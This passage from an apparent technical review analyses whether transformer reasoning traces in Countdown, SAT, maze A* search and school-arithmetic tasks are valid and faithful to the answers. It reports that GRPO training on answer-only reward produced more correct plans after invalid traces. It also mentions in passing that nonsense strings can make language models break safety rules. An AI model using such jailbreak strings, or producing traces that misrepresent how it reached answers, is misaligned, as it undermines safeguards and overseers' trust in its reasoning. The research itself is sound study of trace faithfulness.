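*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used a number game called Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) includes a short example with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and the target 10. The search first tries 2 × 5 = 10, but the 3 is left over, and both 10 + 3 and 10 − 3 miss the target. It goes back and tries 2 × 3 = 6, but adding or subtracting the remaining 5 gives 11 or 1. Finally, it tries 2 + 3 = 5 and reaches 5 + 5 = 10. The training text includes all these steps, even the dead ends, in lines with a fixed form such as "Exploring Operation: 2*5=10, Resulting Numbers: [3, 10]".

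A model with 250 million parameters was trained from scratch on 500,000 such records, produced by 12 simple search strategies. Only 57% of the records reached the target, but the model solved 51.3% of new problems with four numbers, compared with 25.7% for a model trained only on correct solutions without the search.

Gandhi and colleagues did check the traces, and found an average of 2.2 arithmetic errors per trace and about 0.04 errors of all other types combined. Many of these errors don't affect the answer, because the answer in this format is a path within the trace, and a wrong sum in an abandoned branch leaves that path intact.

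Two kinds of further training affected the traces differently. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct and short outputs raised accuracy to 56.5% and cut arithmetic errors to 0.7 per trace. Repeated training on the model's own correct outputs raised accuracy almost as much, to 55.6%, but arithmetic errors fell only to 1.9 per trace. Jumps to a position that the search had never generated became three times as common, though they remained rare at 0.024 per trace. These averages do not show how many traces were free of errors, or whether the correct answers came from traces with fewer errors.

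### SAT solving: checking every token

*Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (Pan, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) contains the most thorough check before the maze study. Its task was Boolean satisfiability (SAT), which means deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. A standard method is to assume a value for a variable, deduce what follows, and go back if there is a conflict. In the formula "(a or b) and (a or not b)", assuming a is false leads to a conflict, because the first part then requires b to be true and the second requires it to be false. The search therefore goes back and makes a true, which satisfies both parts.

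Pan and colleagues trained models with 70 and 160 million parameters on records of this procedure, with 500,000 formulas in each training set. Their program accepted a trace only if every token followed the rules of the procedure, though the model could choose the order of its assumptions and deductions. On formulas with as many variables as in training, the models gave the right answer at least 99.1% of the time in every test, and between 86.1% and 99.4% of their traces were fully correct. Performance dropped sharply on formulas with more variables.

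The gap between answer and trace accuracy was largest when a model that had trained on formulas favouring certain variables was tested on pairs of formulas that differ in a single token, one satisfiable and the other not. On formulas with 11 to 15 variables, 99.8% of its answers were right but only 86.1% of its traces were valid. The model therefore gave a right answer after an invalid trace on at least 13.7% of the formulas.

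Valmeekam and colleagues describe their study as the first rigorous evaluation of trace correctness in models of this type, and list the work on Countdown and SAT among the studies that did not analyse it. Dualformer and most of the Searchformer experiments did not, but Gandhi and colleagues counted errors in the Countdown traces, and Pan and colleagues checked the SAT traces token by token. Neither paper, however, reports the share of correct answers whose trace is also valid.

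## The maze study that checked every step of its models' traces

Valmeekam and colleagues measured how often a correct plan follows a valid trace in mazes. Their study first appeared in 2025 and was then published in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. They used Searchformer's A* notation and scored every output with two programs. One tests whether the plan leads from the start to the goal through free cells, even if it isn't the shortest route. The other, the trace checker, replays the search line by line.

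### Models and mazes

The main model has about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens. The researchers trained it on 500,000 mazes of 30×30 cells, each with its A* trace and a shortest path. *Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper from the same group, reports that training ran for 255,000 steps of eight mazes each, so the model saw every maze about four times. The researchers trained a second model of the same design on 500,000 mazes of the kind Searchformer used. They tested both models on 1,000 new mazes from each of five generators.

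| Generator | How it builds a maze | Loops |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson | random walks start from unvisited cells and join the maze, minus any loops they made on the way | no |
| Kruskal | removes random walls between regions that are not yet connected | no |
| Depth-first search (DFS) | carves a path to a dead end, backs up and carves on, which leaves long corridors | no |
| Drunkard's walk | a random walk digs floor out of solid wall, which leaves caves and open chambers | yes |
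| Searchformer-style | turns 30–50% of the cells into wall at random and discards mazes that are unsolvable or too easy | yes |

In a maze without loops, exactly one route connects any two cells, so the route a search finds is always the shortest, even if the search explores dead ends first.

### What the checker rejects

The earlier 3×3 grid has its start at (0, 0), a wall at (1, 0) and its goal at (2, 0). Its trace is the same here, except that this study leaves out the line that creates the start cell. It begins:

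```
close  0 0 c0 c2
create 0 1 c1 c3
close  0 1 c1 c3
create 0 2 c2 c4
create 1 1 c2 c2
close  1 1 c2 c2
```

The checker keeps its own open and closed lists and updates them after each line. It detects seven types of error, and a small change to the trace can cause any of them.

| Error | A change that causes it |
|---|---|
| Parsing error | "create 1 1 c2", with one cost missing |
| Wall exploration | "create 1 0 c1 c1" after the first line |
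| Invalid neighbour | "create 2 1 c2 c1" straight after "close 0 1 c1 c3", although the two cells do not touch |
| Not in open list | "close 2 1 c3 c1" before any line has created (2, 1) |
| Already closed | a second "close 0 1 c1 c3" |
| Goal not reached | the trace stops one line early, with the goal created but never closed |
| Trace–plan mismatch | every line is right, but the plan goes from (0, 1) to (0, 2) instead of (1, 1) |

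The checker first looks for parsing errors in the whole trace and stops if it finds one. Otherwise it reports only the first line that breaks a rule, because one mistake tends to cause others. Suppose the model omits "create 1 1 c2 c2". The checker then stops at "close 1 1 c2 c2", because (1, 1) is not on the open list. If it continued, the next two lines, which create (1, 2) and (2, 1), would also fail, though the model made only one mistake.

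### What it seems to let through

A* would never write "close 0 2 c2 c4" straight after "create 1 1 c2 c2", because (1, 1) is open and has a smaller f than (0, 2). But if the model writes this, none of the seven errors applies, because the line parses and (0, 2) is free, open and not yet closed. The rest of the trace can then continue legally to the goal.

An earlier version of the study listed this mistake as "Not Lowest f-value". The later version drops it from the list, and its seven error types and the error-free traces add up to exactly 100% for both models. So either the checker no longer tests the order, or it counts such cases under another name, or this was not the first mistake in any of 10,000 traces. The last explanation is hard to believe, but the only way to tell which is correct is to check the code.

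The list doesn't include wrong costs or missing neighbours either. A trace that omits the lines creating (0, 2), (1, 2) and (2, 2) contains none of the seven errors, even though A* would have had to produce all three lines. The same omission could have made Searchformer's shortened traces look more efficient.

A trace that passes these tests therefore records a legal search, though not necessarily an A* search. Every closed cell was on the open list, and every cell got there as a free neighbour of a cell that had already been closed. Following these links back from the goal always leads to the start, so the trace contains a legal path. That path may not be the shortest, but the study doesn't require the shortest, and three of the five kinds of maze have only one path. This looser test may even be better than a strict A* check for judging whether the trace supports the plan, but it is too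 generous for judging whether the model learned A*. A stricter checker could only lower the validity figures below.

### Correct plans and valid traces

On new Wilson mazes, the Wilson-trained model found a correct plan 79.9% of the time, and 97.7% of these plans came with a valid trace. In a test set of 1,000, that makes 781 correct plans after a valid trace and 18 after an invalid one. The Searchformer-style model did worse on the kind of maze it was trained on. It found a correct plan 56.2% of the time, and 81.1% of these plans came with a valid trace, which makes 456 correct plans after a valid trace and 106 after an invalid one.

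The model wrote a faulty trace before 106 of its correct answers, about one in five, even though its training data contained only correct traces. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) says this happened "occasionally", which fits the Wilson model much better than the other model.

The earlier version of the study includes a model trained on only 50,000 Wilson mazes and tested on unfamiliar kinds too. It did as well on Kruskal mazes as on Wilson mazes, presumably because neither kind has loops. On both, about 50% of its plans were correct, and 96% of those correct plans came after valid traces. On DFS mazes, 30.8% of its plans were correct, and 82.1% of those came after valid traces. On Drunkard's-walk mazes it found 25 correct plans in 1,000 attempts, only one of them after a valid trace, and on Searchformer-style mazes it found none.

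The Searchformer-style model was trained on mazes with loops, and its trace validity stayed high on every type of test maze. The table below gives its results in per cent, and those of a second training run that started from different random weights.

| Test mazes | First run: correct plans | First run: validity among correct | Second run: correct plans | Second run: validity as printed | Second run: printed validity ÷ correct plans |
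|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 40.8 | 89.0 | 43.3 | 42.6 | 98.4 |
| Kruskal | 44.6 | 93.0 | 44.3 | 43.6 | 98.4 |
| DFS | 19.9 | 85.4 | 20.6 | 18.7 | 90.8 |
| Drunkard's walk | 62.1 | 85.2 | 66.3 | 62.3 | 94.0 |
| Searchformer-style | 56.2 | 81.1 | 64.9 | 58.9 | 90.8 |

Among the correct answers in the first run, valid traces were least common on the mazes the model had trained on. So traces aren't always more likely to be valid on familiar problems than on unfamiliar ones, although the smaller Wilson model's results suggest that pattern.

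The validity figures printed for the second run are probably shares of all outputs, although the table's heading defines them as shares of the correct plans, as in the first run. In all five rows, the printed figure is slightly below the percentage of outputs that are correct plans, as one would expect if it were a share of all outputs. The last column converts the figures on that assumption, which puts validity between 91% and 98%, higher than in the first run throughout. If the heading were right, a change of random starting weights would have cut validity on Wilson mazes from 89.0% to 42.6% while hardly changing accuracy, which is much less plausible. Even with the converted figures, validity can differ by about ten points between two runs of the same experiment, so small differences between models in this study are not worth interpreting.

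### Longer problems

Accuracy and validity both dropped when the Wilson-trained model had to solve longer problems. Correct plans fell from 67.8% to 16.2%, and validity among them from 87.9% to 51.8%. It is easier to see what happened in numbers per 1,000 problems:

| | Correct plan, valid trace | Correct plan, invalid trace | Wrong plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter problems | 596 | 82 | 322 |
| Longer problems | 84 | 78 | 838 |

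The number of correct plans after an invalid trace barely changed. The model lost most of its correct plans after a valid trace, and these made up nearly all of the loss. The falling percentage therefore doesn't mean that the model succeeded without a valid trace more often than before.

Some of the decline in validity is also a matter of arithmetic, because one bad line invalidates a whole trace. In the Dualformer experiments, A* traces for Searchformer-style mazes of this size averaged 1,538 tokens, or about 300 lines. If each line independently had a 0.07% chance of being wrong, the share of valid traces with 300 lines would be

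0.9993³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.81,

which is close to what the Searchformer-style model achieved. With 3,000 lines and the same error rate, it would be 12%. By the same calculation, a fall from 87.9% to 51.8% needs no loss of reliability per line if the traces become about five times as long. Real errors are hardly independent, and these figures cover only the problems that the model solved, so the calculation is no more than a guide. But it shows how a model can follow the rules almost perfectly and still produce many invalid traces.

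The standard also treats all errors alike. In the 3×3 grid, a model that writes "create 2 2 c3 c2" right after closing (1, 1) has named a cell that isn't adjacent. The checker rejects the trace, even though (2, 2) is not on the path and the mistake doesn't affect the plan. A second score, such as the share of valid lines or whether the lines on the final path are valid, would separate these harmless errors from traces that could not have led to a plan.

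### Where the traces go wrong

Valmeekam and colleagues also counted the errors across all five test sets, a total of 5,000 mazes for each model. The figures are percentages of all outputs, whether or not the plan was correct.

| First error reported | Wilson-trained model | Searchformer-style model |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing error | 35.76 | 31.12 |
| Not in open list | 10.24 | 18.00 |
| Trace–plan mismatch | 8.24 | 6.72 |
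| Wall exploration | 2.98 | 3.34 |
| Goal not reached | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Already closed | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Invalid neighbour | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| No error | 42.60 | 39.72 |

Malformed text is by far the most common problem, which is surprising for a notation with two commands and four numbers per line. The order of the tests probably makes it look more common than it is. A trace that closes a cell illegally in line 5 and omits a number in line 400 counts as a parsing error, so the table doesn't show how many of these traces already contained search errors. An output cut off mid-line by the model's 32,000-token limit would presumably count as a parsing error too.

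The two models almost never created a cell that was not adjacent, so both evidently learned which cells touch each other. They more often failed to keep track of the lists, which requires using output from hundreds of tokens earlier.

In 16% of the Wilson model's otherwise legal traces and 14% of the other model's, the search obeyed the rules but the plan did not match it. Valmeekam and colleagues take these mismatches as a lack of faithfulness between trace and answer. They do show that the model did not simply read the plan off the trace, but that may be because reading it off is hard. The natural way to recover a path is to work backward from the goal, first from (2, 0) to the cell that led there. But the model has to write the plan forward from the start cell. In the grid, it must choose between (0, 2) and (1, 1) right after (0, 1), and nothing in the lines that create them shows which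 one leads to the goal. A model that follows its trace imperfectly would produce the same mismatch as one that ignores it.

The researchers then applied a checker to the original Searchformer models, which have 15 to 175 million parameters. They collected 6,400 outputs in each of five runs and found a significant number of correct plans after invalid traces at every model size. They also found errors in fewer than 1% of the traces in these models' training data, and wrote their own version of A* for the new mazes to avoid the problem. Because the Searchformer models have a different architecture and came from a different team, the result helps confirm that correct plans can follow invalid traces under more than one training setup. In the Searchformer experiment with fixed tie-breaking, however, the models reproduced the entire A* trace on more than 90% of the test mazes, so a correct plan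 could have followed an invalid trace on fewer than 10%.

### How loose is the link?

Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that trace validity and plan correctness are only loosely connected, and that a valid trace does not perfectly predict a correct plan. The second conclusion is plainly true, but their data support a stronger claim than the first.

Averaged over the five test sets in the published tables, 44.7% of the Searchformer-style model's outputs had a correct plan, 39.7% had an error-free trace, and 38.7% had both. About 97% of the error-free traces therefore came with a correct plan, compared with 10% of the rejected ones. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which counts a plan that contradicts its trace as an error. If these mismatches count as valid traces instead, the figures are at least 83% and at most 11%. The exact values depend on how many of the mismatched plans were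 correct, since a plan can depart from its trace and still reach the goal in a maze with loops. Under either scoring, plans with valid traces were much more likely to be correct.

In the mathematical solutions from the first section, half of the correct answers came with at least one wrong step. On familiar mazes, the share was 2% for one model and 19% for the other, even though the standard was equally strict and the traces were far longer. The comparison is rough, because a language model judged the mathematical steps and a program judged the maze steps.

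The researchers can fairly claim that a correct plan does not guarantee a valid trace, even with perfect training data. A correct plan is weaker evidence of a valid trace on long problems and, for some models, on unfamiliar ones. About one in five of the Searchformer-style model's correct plans came with an invalid trace.

The strong association also leaves open whether the model needs the trace to find the plan. An easy maze makes both a valid trace and a correct plan more likely, so the two could occur together even if neither depended on the other. Testing this requires changing the traces and measuring the effect on the plans, so the researchers trained models on traces from other mazes.

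### Trace length and difficulty

People often take a long trace as a sign that a model worked hard on a difficult problem. This can be tested on mazes, because the number of A* operations measures exactly how difficult a maze is, at least for A*. Palod and colleagues compared that number with the length of the Wilson-trained model's traces.

The usual statistic is the rank correlation, which is 1 if the harder of any two mazes always gets the longer trace and 0 if there is no such tendency. It was 0.98 on new Wilson mazes and 0.02, indistinguishable from zero, on Searchformer-style mazes.

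The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because the model had learned to imitate A* on mazes of exactly this kind, and a close imitation of an A* trace will be about as long as the original. The second figure, the correlation of 0.02, describes the length of failed attempts, since the smaller Wilson model solved no Searchformer-style mazes and nothing suggests that the larger one did much better. It is a good reason not to infer difficulty from length when nobody knows whether the model can do the task, but it is weak evidence about attempts that succeed.

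Palod and colleagues also propose that trace length depends on how far a problem is from the training data, rather than on its difficulty. A fairer test would use mazes that are unfamiliar but solvable. The Searchformer-style model could be tested this way, since it solved 62.1% of the Drunkard's-walk mazes without training on any. The researchers also suggest that methods for shortening traces may be based on a flawed premise. But shorter traces save computation whatever their length indicates, as long as the answers stay correct.

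Their most vivid result comes from mazes with no obstacles. Four rings of wall surround an open square of 22×22 cells that contains the start and goal. In the printed example, the start is at (18, 11) and the goal is four moves away at (15, 12). A* needs 25 lines, or 125 tokens, to solve it. The Wilson-trained model solved 5 of 100 such mazes, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit.

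These mazes are trivial for a person but not always for A*. In the printed example, A* closes all eight cells of the rectangle between start and goal because they all have f = 4, which leaves the routes tied. With start and goal in opposite corners, the rectangle would include all 484 open cells. Even so, the model's longest traces are too long to be A* searches. A* closes each cell at most once and, in an empty square, creates each cell at most once, so an A* trace has at most about 970 lines, or 4,800 tokens.

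Kambhampati, who worked on both papers, attributes such failures to what he calls "approximate retrieval". He told Quanta Magazine that this lies somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching, and that he thinks models mostly don't learn the algorithm behind the steps they imitate. The results on empty mazes fit this view, but they would also fit if the model had learned a definite but wrong procedure.

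When A* closes a cell, it looks at each free neighbour and skips those already on one of its lists, unless it has found a shorter route to them. A simpler rule is to create every free neighbour except the one the search came from. In a maze without loops, the two rules produce the same trace, because the search can never reach a cell by a second route. None of the 500,000 Wilson mazes has loops, so the model could not learn from the training data which rule A* uses.

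In an open square, the rules give different results almost immediately. The cell (17, 12) in the printed example is a neighbour of both (17, 11) and (18, 12). A* creates it once, while the simpler rule creates it twice, and each copy produces further copies of the cells beyond it. There are 184,756 shortest routes to a cell ten columns and ten rows away, so a search with the simpler rule would run out of tokens long before following them all.

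This is a guess about the model, and it can't explain every failure. Some of the runs that never ended were on very easy problems, but with start and goal only four moves apart, the simpler rule would add a few lines and then finish. Training a model on a mixture of mazes with and without loops would help to separate the two explanations. If that model still failed on empty squares, the training data would no longer explain the failure.

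## The same mazes with mismatched traces and with reinforcement learning

Valid traces and correct plans may occur together only because both are more likely on easy mazes. To test whether the meaning of the steps matters, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the A* traces among the 500,000 training mazes. Each maze kept its own correct plan but was paired with the search trace from a different maze.

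In the earlier 3×3 grid, the start is (0, 0) and the goal is (2, 0). A swapped training example for it could look like this:

```
close  2 2 c0 c3
create 1 2 c1 c2
create 2 1 c1 c2
...
plan 0 0
plan 0 1
plan 1 1
plan 2 1
plan 2 0
```

The trace correctly records a search from (2, 2) to (0, 1), but in a different maze. It still has the right notation and a typical length. Because the shuffle is random, however, it carries no information about this maze's plan:

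P(plan | maze, swapped trace) = P(plan | maze).

If traces help only because their steps lead to the plan, a model trained on swapped traces should do no better than one trained on mazes and plans alone.

### Accuracy with swapped traces

The table gives the percentage of correct plans on 1,000 new mazes of each kind.

| Test mazes | Wilson training, answers only | Wilson training, correct traces | Wilson training, swapped traces | Searchformer-style training, correct traces | Searchformer-style training, swapped traces |
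|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 | 40.8 | 45.8 |
| Kruskal | 6.9 | 83.2 | 85.0 | 44.6 | 51.0 |
| DFS | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 | 19.9 | 29.0 |
| Drunkard's walk | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 | 62.1 | 95.4 |
| Searchformer-style | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 56.2 | 89.1 |

The prediction failed. On Wilson mazes, swapped traces raised accuracy from 10.0% to 83.3%, slightly more than correct traces did. The 3.4-point difference is too small to interpret, since changing only the random starting weights moved the Searchformer-style model's accuracy by 8.7 points on its own kind of maze.

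The differences of about 33 points on the two kinds of maze with loops are much harder to dismiss. When Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the Searchformer-style training from other starting weights, the swapped model still led by about 22 points on both. A model trained on a different shuffle of the traces scored 92.5% on the cave-like Drunkard's-walk mazes and 86.4% on Searchformer-style ones. The lead on mazes without loops was smaller in every run, between 2 and 11 points. The researchers report no such repeats for the Wilson models.

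The models trained on mismatched traces never wrote a valid trace. They usually began at the start cell of a different maze, so the checker rejected the first line because that cell was either not on the open list or a wall in the current maze.

Swapped traces may do better partly because they are easier to write. A model trained on correct traces has to follow hundreds of cells in the maze it was given, and if it loses track, it may never reach the plan. With swapped training traces, the model can write any plausible search and then answer. The error counts fit this explanation. Across the five test sets, 31.1% of the outputs of the Searchformer-style model trained on correct traces were malformed, compared with 4.5% for the one trained on swapped traces. This 27-point gap is larger than the 17-point gap in average accuracy (62.1% with swapped traces and 44.7% with correct ones).

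The experiment shows that training on traces can raise accuracy on this task even when the traces don't match the problem. It doesn't show that the plans of the model trained on correct traces are independent of its traces, because the model trained on mismatched traces is a different network. Testing the original model would require changing its trace before it generates the plan.

### Partly swapped data

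Valmeekam and colleagues also swapped only some of the traces, in a smaller set of 50,000 Wilson mazes. Accuracy was high when all the traces were correct or all were swapped and lower in between, at 64.7% with a quarter swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters.

They conclude that traces need to be consistent rather than correct. Kambhampati and colleagues read the curve the same way and suggest that the model needs a regular pattern to fit. Consistency might explain the dip in the middle of the curve, but it can't explain why swapped traces help at all. The answer-only data is also perfectly consistent, since it has nothing between the maze and the plan, yet the model trained on it did worst.

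The dip could also have a simpler cause, which is that the model has too few examples of each kind of trace. The first line of a trace gives the start cell, so a model can tell almost at once whether the trace belongs to the maze. It can then learn to use the traces that fit and ignore the others, but when half of the traces are swapped, it has only 25,000 examples for learning each behavior. Adding swapped examples to a full set of 50,000 correct ones, instead of replacing some of them, would test this. The dip also needs confirmation, because it is shallow and the researchers report no repeat runs for the mixtures.

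### What reinforcement learning did to the traces

The researchers then trained the models further with GRPO on 10,000 new mazes of the kind each model already knew, with 16 attempts per maze. On its own kind of maze, the Searchformer-style model with correct traces improved from 56.2% to 89.1% correct plans, while validity among correct answers fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Multiplying the two figures gives the share of all problems with both a correct plan and a valid trace:

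| Checkpoint | Correct plan, valid trace | Correct plan, invalid trace | Wrong plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.6% | 10.6% | 43.8% |
| 70 | 53.8% | 28.6% | 17.6% |
| 140 | 38.7% | 50.4% | 10.9% |

The share of all problems with both a correct plan and a valid trace fell from about 46% to about 39%, so the whole net gain in accuracy consists of correct plans after invalid traces. Up to checkpoint 70, correct plans with valid traces became more common, and validity among correct answers fell only because correct plans with invalid traces increased faster. Correct plans with valid traces became less common only after that checkpoint.

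Kambhampati and colleagues find it unsurprising that GRPO does not improve validity, because the reward ignores the trace and training merely favours outputs that end in a correct answer. However, this argument does not predict a fall. Let v be the share of outputs with a valid trace, a the success rate after valid traces and b the success rate after invalid ones. Among the successful outputs, the share with a valid trace is

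va / (va + (1 − v)b),

which is larger than v whenever a is larger than b. Before GRPO, valid traces led to correct plans far more often than invalid ones did, so simply favouring successful outputs would have raised validity.

The model must therefore have become better at producing a correct plan after an invalid trace. If nearly every valid trace ended in a correct plan, as the earlier counts suggest, its success rate in those cases rose from about 20% (10.6 out of 54.4) to about 82% (50.4 out of 61.3).

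The error counts suggest how this happened. Over all five test sets, traces whose first error was closing a cell that was not on the open list rose from 18.0% to 40.2%, while malformed traces fell from 31.1% to 21.7%. Because the checker looks for malformed text first, some traces previously counted as malformed may also have contained the closing error, but this can explain at most 9.4 points of the 22.2-point rise. GRPO may have led the model to skip "create" lines, which would produce exactly this error and which the reward does not penalize. Comparing trace lengths before and after GRPO would help test this.

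The Wilson model with correct traces behaved differently under GRPO. On Wilson mazes, its accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6% and validity among correct answers from 97.1% to 98.2%, so correct plans with valid traces grew from about 78% to 88% of all problems. The rise in validity is too small to draw conclusions from, since another table in the study lists the same model at 97.7% before GRPO. For DFS mazes, the two tables differ more, listing validity before GRPO as 87.4% and 92.0%, compared with 92.9% afterwards. Validity does not appear to have declined on either type of maze.

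For models trained on partly swapped Wilson data, the direction depended on the mixture:

| Traces swapped in training | Correct plans before GRPO | Correct plans after GRPO | Validity among correct before | Validity among correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a quarter | 64.7% | 82.5% | 84.9% | 91.9% |
| half | 61.8% | 87.9% | 81.2% | 73.6% |
| three quarters | 60.0% | 91.2% | 30.3% | 13.2% |

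GRPO seems to strengthen whichever behavior already produces many correct plans, but this can't fully explain the results. Before GRPO, the quarter-swapped model produced correct plans after invalid traces on about 10% of problems, almost the same as the Searchformer-style model, yet its trace validity rose with training. The kind of maze may also matter. In a maze with loops, several routes count as correct, so a flawed search has more chances to end in an acceptable plan.

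GRPO also improved the fully swapped models. The one trained on Wilson mazes then solved 99.5% of them, and the one trained on Searchformer-style mazes solved 98.5% of those, but both still produced no valid traces.

### A weak answer-only baseline

On Wilson mazes, the model trained on swapped traces scored 73 points higher than the model trained on answers alone. If the swapped-trace model learned to ignore the trace, which is the best policy when the trace carries no information, that would explain why swapped traces do little harm. But a model that ignored the trace completely should perform like the answer-only model, unless something is wrong with how that model learns.

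In *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024) trained small models on 100,000 mazes and their shortest paths, without traces. With ordinary next-token training, where the model predicts each token from the ones before it, a model with 8 million parameters solved 18.8% of 30×30 DFS mazes. A model of the same size solved 93.8% when trained with a different method, which hides a random part of the sequence and has the model predict the hidden tokens from the rest. On Searchformer's mazes, this method reached 85.5%, compared with 70.2% for a model with 175 million parameters trained on correct A* traces. The two methods also used somewhat different network designs on the DFS mazes, though Nolte and colleagues chose the design that worked better for next-token training when testing that method.

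*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) explains how next-token training can fail on a simpler task. Several arms lead away from a start node, and the model must write out the arm that ends at a given target. Only the choice of arm requires planning. During training the model sees the correct path so far, so it can predict each later node by looking up a single connection. Almost all of the training signal reinforces this shortcut, and the model chooses the arm no better than chance. On small graphs, hiding or randomly replacing earlier nodes of the path during training made the task learnable.

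Wilson mazes probably offer a similar shortcut. The generator connects the points of a 15×15 lattice through single cells, and each connecting cell has only one way forward, so about half the steps in a plan require no choice. It's less clear why a swapped trace would help, since swapping leaves the correct path just as visible during training.

Valmeekam and colleagues report answer-only training just for Wilson mazes, so their study doesn't show how much the swapped traces contributed to the 89.1% on Searchformer-style mazes. The models trained from scratch were also all the same size and trained on the same task. Qwen3-8B, a much larger pretrained model, solved 99.7% of Wilson mazes after training on answers alone, which left almost no room for swapped traces to improve the result.

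### Extra computation, practice or a learned prompt

These models are transformers, a type of network that passes each token through the same fixed number of layers and lets each position use information from all earlier ones. A trace of 1,500 tokens therefore gives the model 1,500 more positions at which to work on the maze before it starts the plan, regardless of the tokens' content.

Large pretrained models do benefit from such positions on some tasks. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) describes tests that put dots, numbers or letters of the alphabet between a question and its answer. This filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Filler before the question did not, which is consistent with the models using the extra positions to work on the question. A later model, Kimi K2.5, wrote the filler itself in most attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on systems of equations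 rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots.

However, extra positions don't always help. In a multiplication test in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), filler made of words such as the names of animals or fruits cut accuracy from 90.6% to almost zero. Filler also can't record an intermediate result for the next step to use. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) reports in its review of earlier work that filler nearly matched real traces on a task whose parts a model can compute in parallel, but did not seem to replace traces in which each step builds on another.

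Puduppully and colleagues, whose team overlaps with that of the maze study, applied swapped traces to school arithmetic. The swapped model answered 81.7% of familiar problems correctly, compared with 87.6% for a model with no trace. So extra positions alone did not help, even though the answer-only model had room to improve. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar mazes change the layout within a grid of fixed size, while harder arithmetic problems require a longer chain of dependent steps. This could explain why swapped models cope with new kinds of maze but not with longer arithmetic problems. It doesn't explain why swapped traces lowered accuracy on familiar arithmetic problems. The weak answer-only baseline for mazes may account for much of the difference between the maze and arithmetic results.

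Swapped traces could also help during training rather than when the model answers. To predict the next line of any A* trace, a model has to learn which cells touch and how costs change from one cell to the next. This knowledge is useful for every maze, and the answer-only model has to learn it from the much shorter plans. *Ablate-to-Validate* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, makes the related point that intermediate tokens can support training without giving the model information when it answers.

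Valmeekam and colleagues prefer to think of traces as learned additions to the prompt, though they call the idea speculative. For a task T, there may be some added text A such that

P(model solves T given T + A) > P(model solves T given T alone).

Training would then teach the model to produce a suitable A for each T, and A would not have to make sense to a person. They cite as a precedent strings of apparent nonsense that get language models to break their safety rules. They suggest that the added text may bring a problem closer to the model's training data.

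The inequality holds for any text that helps, including a valid trace or a row of dots, so by itself it describes the benefit without explaining it. The claim that the model fits the added text to each task is more specific, but it is hard to reconcile with the models trained on swapped traces. Those traces were unrelated to the mazes, so nothing in training before GRPO encouraged the models to write different traces for different mazes. GRPO rewards any dependence on the maze that improves the plan, so the claim may describe the models better after that stage.

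### Experiments that could separate these explanations

*Ablate-to-Validate* recommends changing the content of intermediate tokens while keeping their number and position fixed. Applied to the mazes, with one further test that moves the trace, this leads to different predictions:

| Change | If extra computation helps | If practice with the notation helps | If the model fits the trace to each maze |
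|---|---|---|---|
| Train with one repeated filler token instead of the swapped trace | accuracy stays high | accuracy falls | accuracy falls |
| Train with the swapped trace placed before the maze | accuracy falls | accuracy stays high | accuracy falls |
| After training, exchange traces of equal length between test mazes | no change | no change | accuracy falls |

Moving the trace in front of the maze is the most informative change, because the model still learns from the same tokens but can't use their positions to work on the maze, which it hasn't seen yet. If accuracy fell only partway in the first two tests, both extra computation and practice would probably contribute.

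Swapping finished traces between mazes requires no new training, and it would be just as useful on the model trained on correct traces. If that model's plan depends on the trace, a trace from another maze should ruin the plan. If its accuracy hardly changed, even its valid traces would be unfaithful. Valmeekam and colleagues report none of these tests.

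## School arithmetic with a known dependency graph: the iGSM study

An A* trace logs a search, and a model must still recover the plan from it. A worked arithmetic solution is more directly useful because its last step gives the answer. If the meaning of a trace helps anywhere, it should help here. Puduppully and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with iGSM, a generator of artificial school problems. Ye, Xu and colleagues introduced iGSM in *Physics of Language Models* (2024) to study whether small models learn to reason.

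### Word problems generated from a graph

The generator arranges things in layers, such as habitats, animals and organs. For each problem it chooses which animals live in which habitats and which organs they have, then draws a graph that records which quantities each of the others depends on. It writes one sentence for each stated quantity and shuffles the sentences. The main example of Puduppully and colleagues states that:

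- each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees;
- each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the intestine);
- each estuary has 2 walruses;
- each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.

The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that only the remainder after division by 23 counts, so 21 + 18 = 39 becomes 16. The solution has five steps:

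| Quantity | Computation | Source of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| w, ilea in each manatee | w = 18 | stated |
| A, manatees in each salt marsh | A = 3 + w = 21 | stated |
| Q, salivary glands in each manatee | Q = A = 21 | stated |
| m, organs in each manatee | m = Q + w = 39 → 16 | implied by the layers |
| z, organs in each salt marsh | z = A × m = 336 → 14 | implied by the layers |

The walruses play no part, and no sentence of the problem mentions the last two totals.

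The actual wording is clumsier than this paraphrase. A typical sentence is "The number of each Manatee's Ileum equals 18", and a typical step is "Define Manatee's Ileum as w; so w = 18." These rigid templates make checking possible because every quantity has one name and every sentence stands for one equation. iGSM also defines what a total includes, which free prose leaves open. A total covers only the items that the problem mentions, and it is 0 if there are none. Without this rule, a reader might object to the fourth step because a real manatee has a heart. The puzzle about geckos and lizards had no such rule to decide between its two readings.

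### What the checker accepts

The checker of Puduppully and colleagues parses the trace and then tests whether:

1. every letter has an earlier definition;
2. each step uses exactly the quantities that the graph prescribes;
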